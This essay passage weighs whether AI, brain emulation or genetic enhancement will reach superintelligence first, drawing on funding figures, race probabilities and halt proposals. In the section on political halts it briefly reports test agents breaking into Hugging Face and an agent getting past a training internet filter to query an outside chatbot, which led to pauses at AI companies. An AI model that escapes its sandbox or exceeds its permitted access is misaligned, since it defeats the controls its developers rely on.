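How quickly each route advances depends partly on how many people work on it and how much they can spend. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Some of that pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the budgets of the other routes.

Schons says that only a few hundred researchers worldwide work on brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the number below 500. Schons thinks an organised effort to record, scan and model the brains of insects or young fish would cost about $100 million. The four companies plan to spend that much in a little over an hour. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder, planned $2–4 million of grants in 2026 for human self-enhancement and empowerment, an amount the four companies plan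 to spend in less than three minutes.

These comparisons exaggerate the difference, because other fields do much of the work that genetic enhancement and emulation require. Fertility clinics, stem-cell laboratories and large genetic databases all help genetic enhancement, though few of the people involved are trying to create geniuses. Ordinary neuroscience also helps emulation.

AI also has a commercial advantage, because developers can sell each model and use the income to help pay for the next. An emulated mouse would be useful to some drug researchers, but its market would be far smaller than a chatbot's. Genetics is in between, since parents already pay to screen embryos for disease and would probably pay for better methods.

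Of AI's rivals, brain emulation would probably gain the most from an AI-sized budget. Schons's optimistic budget for a human emulation is tens of billions of dollars, and the four companies spend $30 billion in about two weeks. A government could speed up the scanning by buying thousands of microscopes and imaging different parts of a brain at once, but it couldn't make genetically enhanced children grow up faster.

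### How the routes speed one another up

The race calculation also treats the routes as independent, which they aren't. Bostrom expected that smarter people would develop AI sooner. Any such effect from genetics is decades away, but a treatment that worked on adults could speed up AI much earlier.

Enhanced people could also work on enhancement. A reader of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* suggested that nobody needs a method that adds seven standard deviations of intelligence, because people two standard deviations smarter could invent the next method. The reply was that most of the easy methods take a generation, and that even an adult who suddenly gained two standard deviations might need ten years to master a new field. This process could work, but each round would take long enough for AI developers to train dozens of models.

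AI can also help the biological routes. The forum post *Biological superintelligence a solution to AI safety* proposes speeding up the science behind biological superintelligence with AI that is better than GPT-4 or the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold 2 but still below AGI. According to the post, how much this could achieve depends on how slowly and smoothly AI approaches AGI. If such AI came only two years before AGI, biologists would hardly have time to use it.

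Schons expects AI to speed up some parts of emulation enormously, as it already has with tracing neurons. But he doubts that the gains will multiply across a project with dozens of steps that each depend on the one before. Preparing brain tissue can go only as fast as the chemistry allows, and people need years of practice to do it well.

If AI halved the ten years of research that genetic enhancement still needs, the total time would fall only from 30 years to 25, because the children would still take 20 years to grow up. Assuming AI has a 5% chance each year of reaching superintelligence, the chance that genetic enhancement gets there first would rise from 21% to 28%. But AI is also speeding up AI research. If that doubled AI's yearly chance to 10%, the chance for genetic enhancement would drop to 7%. To keep its original odds, a rival route would have to speed up as much as AI research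 does, and genetic enhancement can't because AI doesn't shorten childhood.

### What would come second

If AI comes first, it could help people finish the other routes. Emulation would be more likely to come second, because an AI could run the software and design the experiments, leaving mainly the physical work of preparing and imaging a whole brain. Technicians would probably test the method on mice first, and the work might take years rather than decades. Genetically enhanced children would still have to grow up. People might also lose interest in either route once they had a superintelligence to consult, and no other route would follow if the AI killed everyone, as Yudkowsky fears.

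If emulation came first, it would probably not stay ahead of AI. In a passage reprinted in *brain emulation*, an online index of book excerpts, Bostrom calls AI "an ultimately more powerful form of machine intelligence". He suggests that AI could combine all the available computing power in one giant intellect, while emulations might surpass humanity only in speed and numbers. *Superintelligence 27* adds that the later transition from emulation to AI should be less explosive, because the emulations would already be numerous and fast.

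The first human emulation might not be the first superintelligence either. The same index quotes James Miller's *Singularity Rising*, which imagines an emulation running on computers that double in speed every year. If it started at 1/120 of normal speed, like the Fudan model, it would take about seven years to reach human speed and ten more to think a thousand times faster. AI developers would have the same computers during those 17 years. At a 5% chance each year, AI would have a 58% chance of becoming superintelligent in that time, even without help from the emulation.

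### What could reverse the order

A technical plateau in AI would help every rival route. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. If AI's yearly chance of reaching superintelligence fell to 1%, a route that needed 30 years would come first 74% of the time. But some companies facing a plateau would look to the brain for new ideas. Their money might speed up neuroscience and still lead to neuromorphic AI, so the first superintelligence could still be a machine.

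A shortage of chips or electricity would affect the routes more unevenly. A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan, for example, would set AI back by years. It would also hurt emulation, since emulating one human would take about 20,000 AI chips by Schons's figures. Only the biological routes would clearly benefit, because geneticists need far less computing. But the shortage would have to last decades for the children to grow up, and companies would have strong reasons to end it sooner by building factories and power stations elsewhere.

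A political halt could last longer, because governments could deliberately keep it in place. Several AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, but never for long. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but still finished training three models between July and October.

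OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent got past an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

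These pauses show that companies will stop for a while when their own systems alarm them, but they barely affect which route comes first. If AI has a 5% chance each year of reaching superintelligence, a complete two-week halt in its development raises the chance that a route needing 30 years gets there first by about 0.04 percentage points.

A company also has little reason to stop for years while its competitors carry on. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to coordinate. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, which would slow progress but not ban development.

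Governments haven't imposed a halt either. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI. On the same day, he and six companies signed a voluntary accord, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors. A lasting halt would need at least the United States and China, which have so far agreed only to talk. A disaster much worse than the break-in at Hugging Face could change that quickly, so a long halt is possible, but nothing in 2026 came close to one.

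### The proposal to enhance humans first

Some people want a long halt so that humans can become more intelligent before anyone builds a superintelligent AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is the best-known organisation to argue for stopping. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues for enhancement. It says alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, is probably solvable in principle but far beyond what today's researchers could get right on the first critical try. It suggests that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might be better at noticing their own blind spots and could have a chance. They would also begin with ordinary human motives, which an AI might lack.

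In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, argues more broadly that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones. Almost anyone can injure a patient with a knife, for example, but only someone with a surgeon's knowledge can help. If extra intelligence also brought cures and prosperity, people would have less reason to gamble on AI. Brighter AI researchers might also see the danger more clearly and refuse to continue their work.

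He also applies a reversal test. He argues that if making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk from AI, making them more intelligent probably would, because today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one. The premise is weak, since a population that couldn't design computer chips would be in no danger from AI, however badly off it was in other ways. tsvibt accepts that some enhanced people would work on making AI more powerful, but replies that changing a society that rewards such work also takes more brainpower. That may be true, but the enhanced AI developers could finish their work before anyone managed to change society.

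Bostrom supported enhancing people first, whether or not AI development was halted. He wrote in The Conversation that having more competent people manage the arrival of machine intelligence would seem beneficial on balance, even if they brought it about somewhat sooner.

These are claims about what would be desirable. Supporters want a halt largely because they expect AI to come first without one, and If Anyone Builds It says that enhancement would be neither easy nor guaranteed. Supporters also disagree about how much time there is. Benson-Tilsen wrote that "we probably have time" for enhanced children to grow up, while a reader who had spent years researching enhancement before switching to AI alignment thought there wasn't time for even one generation.

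The race calculation suggests that the halt would have to last roughly 16 or 17 years to give a 30-year rival an even chance if AI otherwise had a 5% chance of arriving each year, and about 23 years if it had a 10% chance. Even then, the first superintelligence might be a machine. Many supporters want enhanced people to solve alignment, and those people could then build the AI safely.
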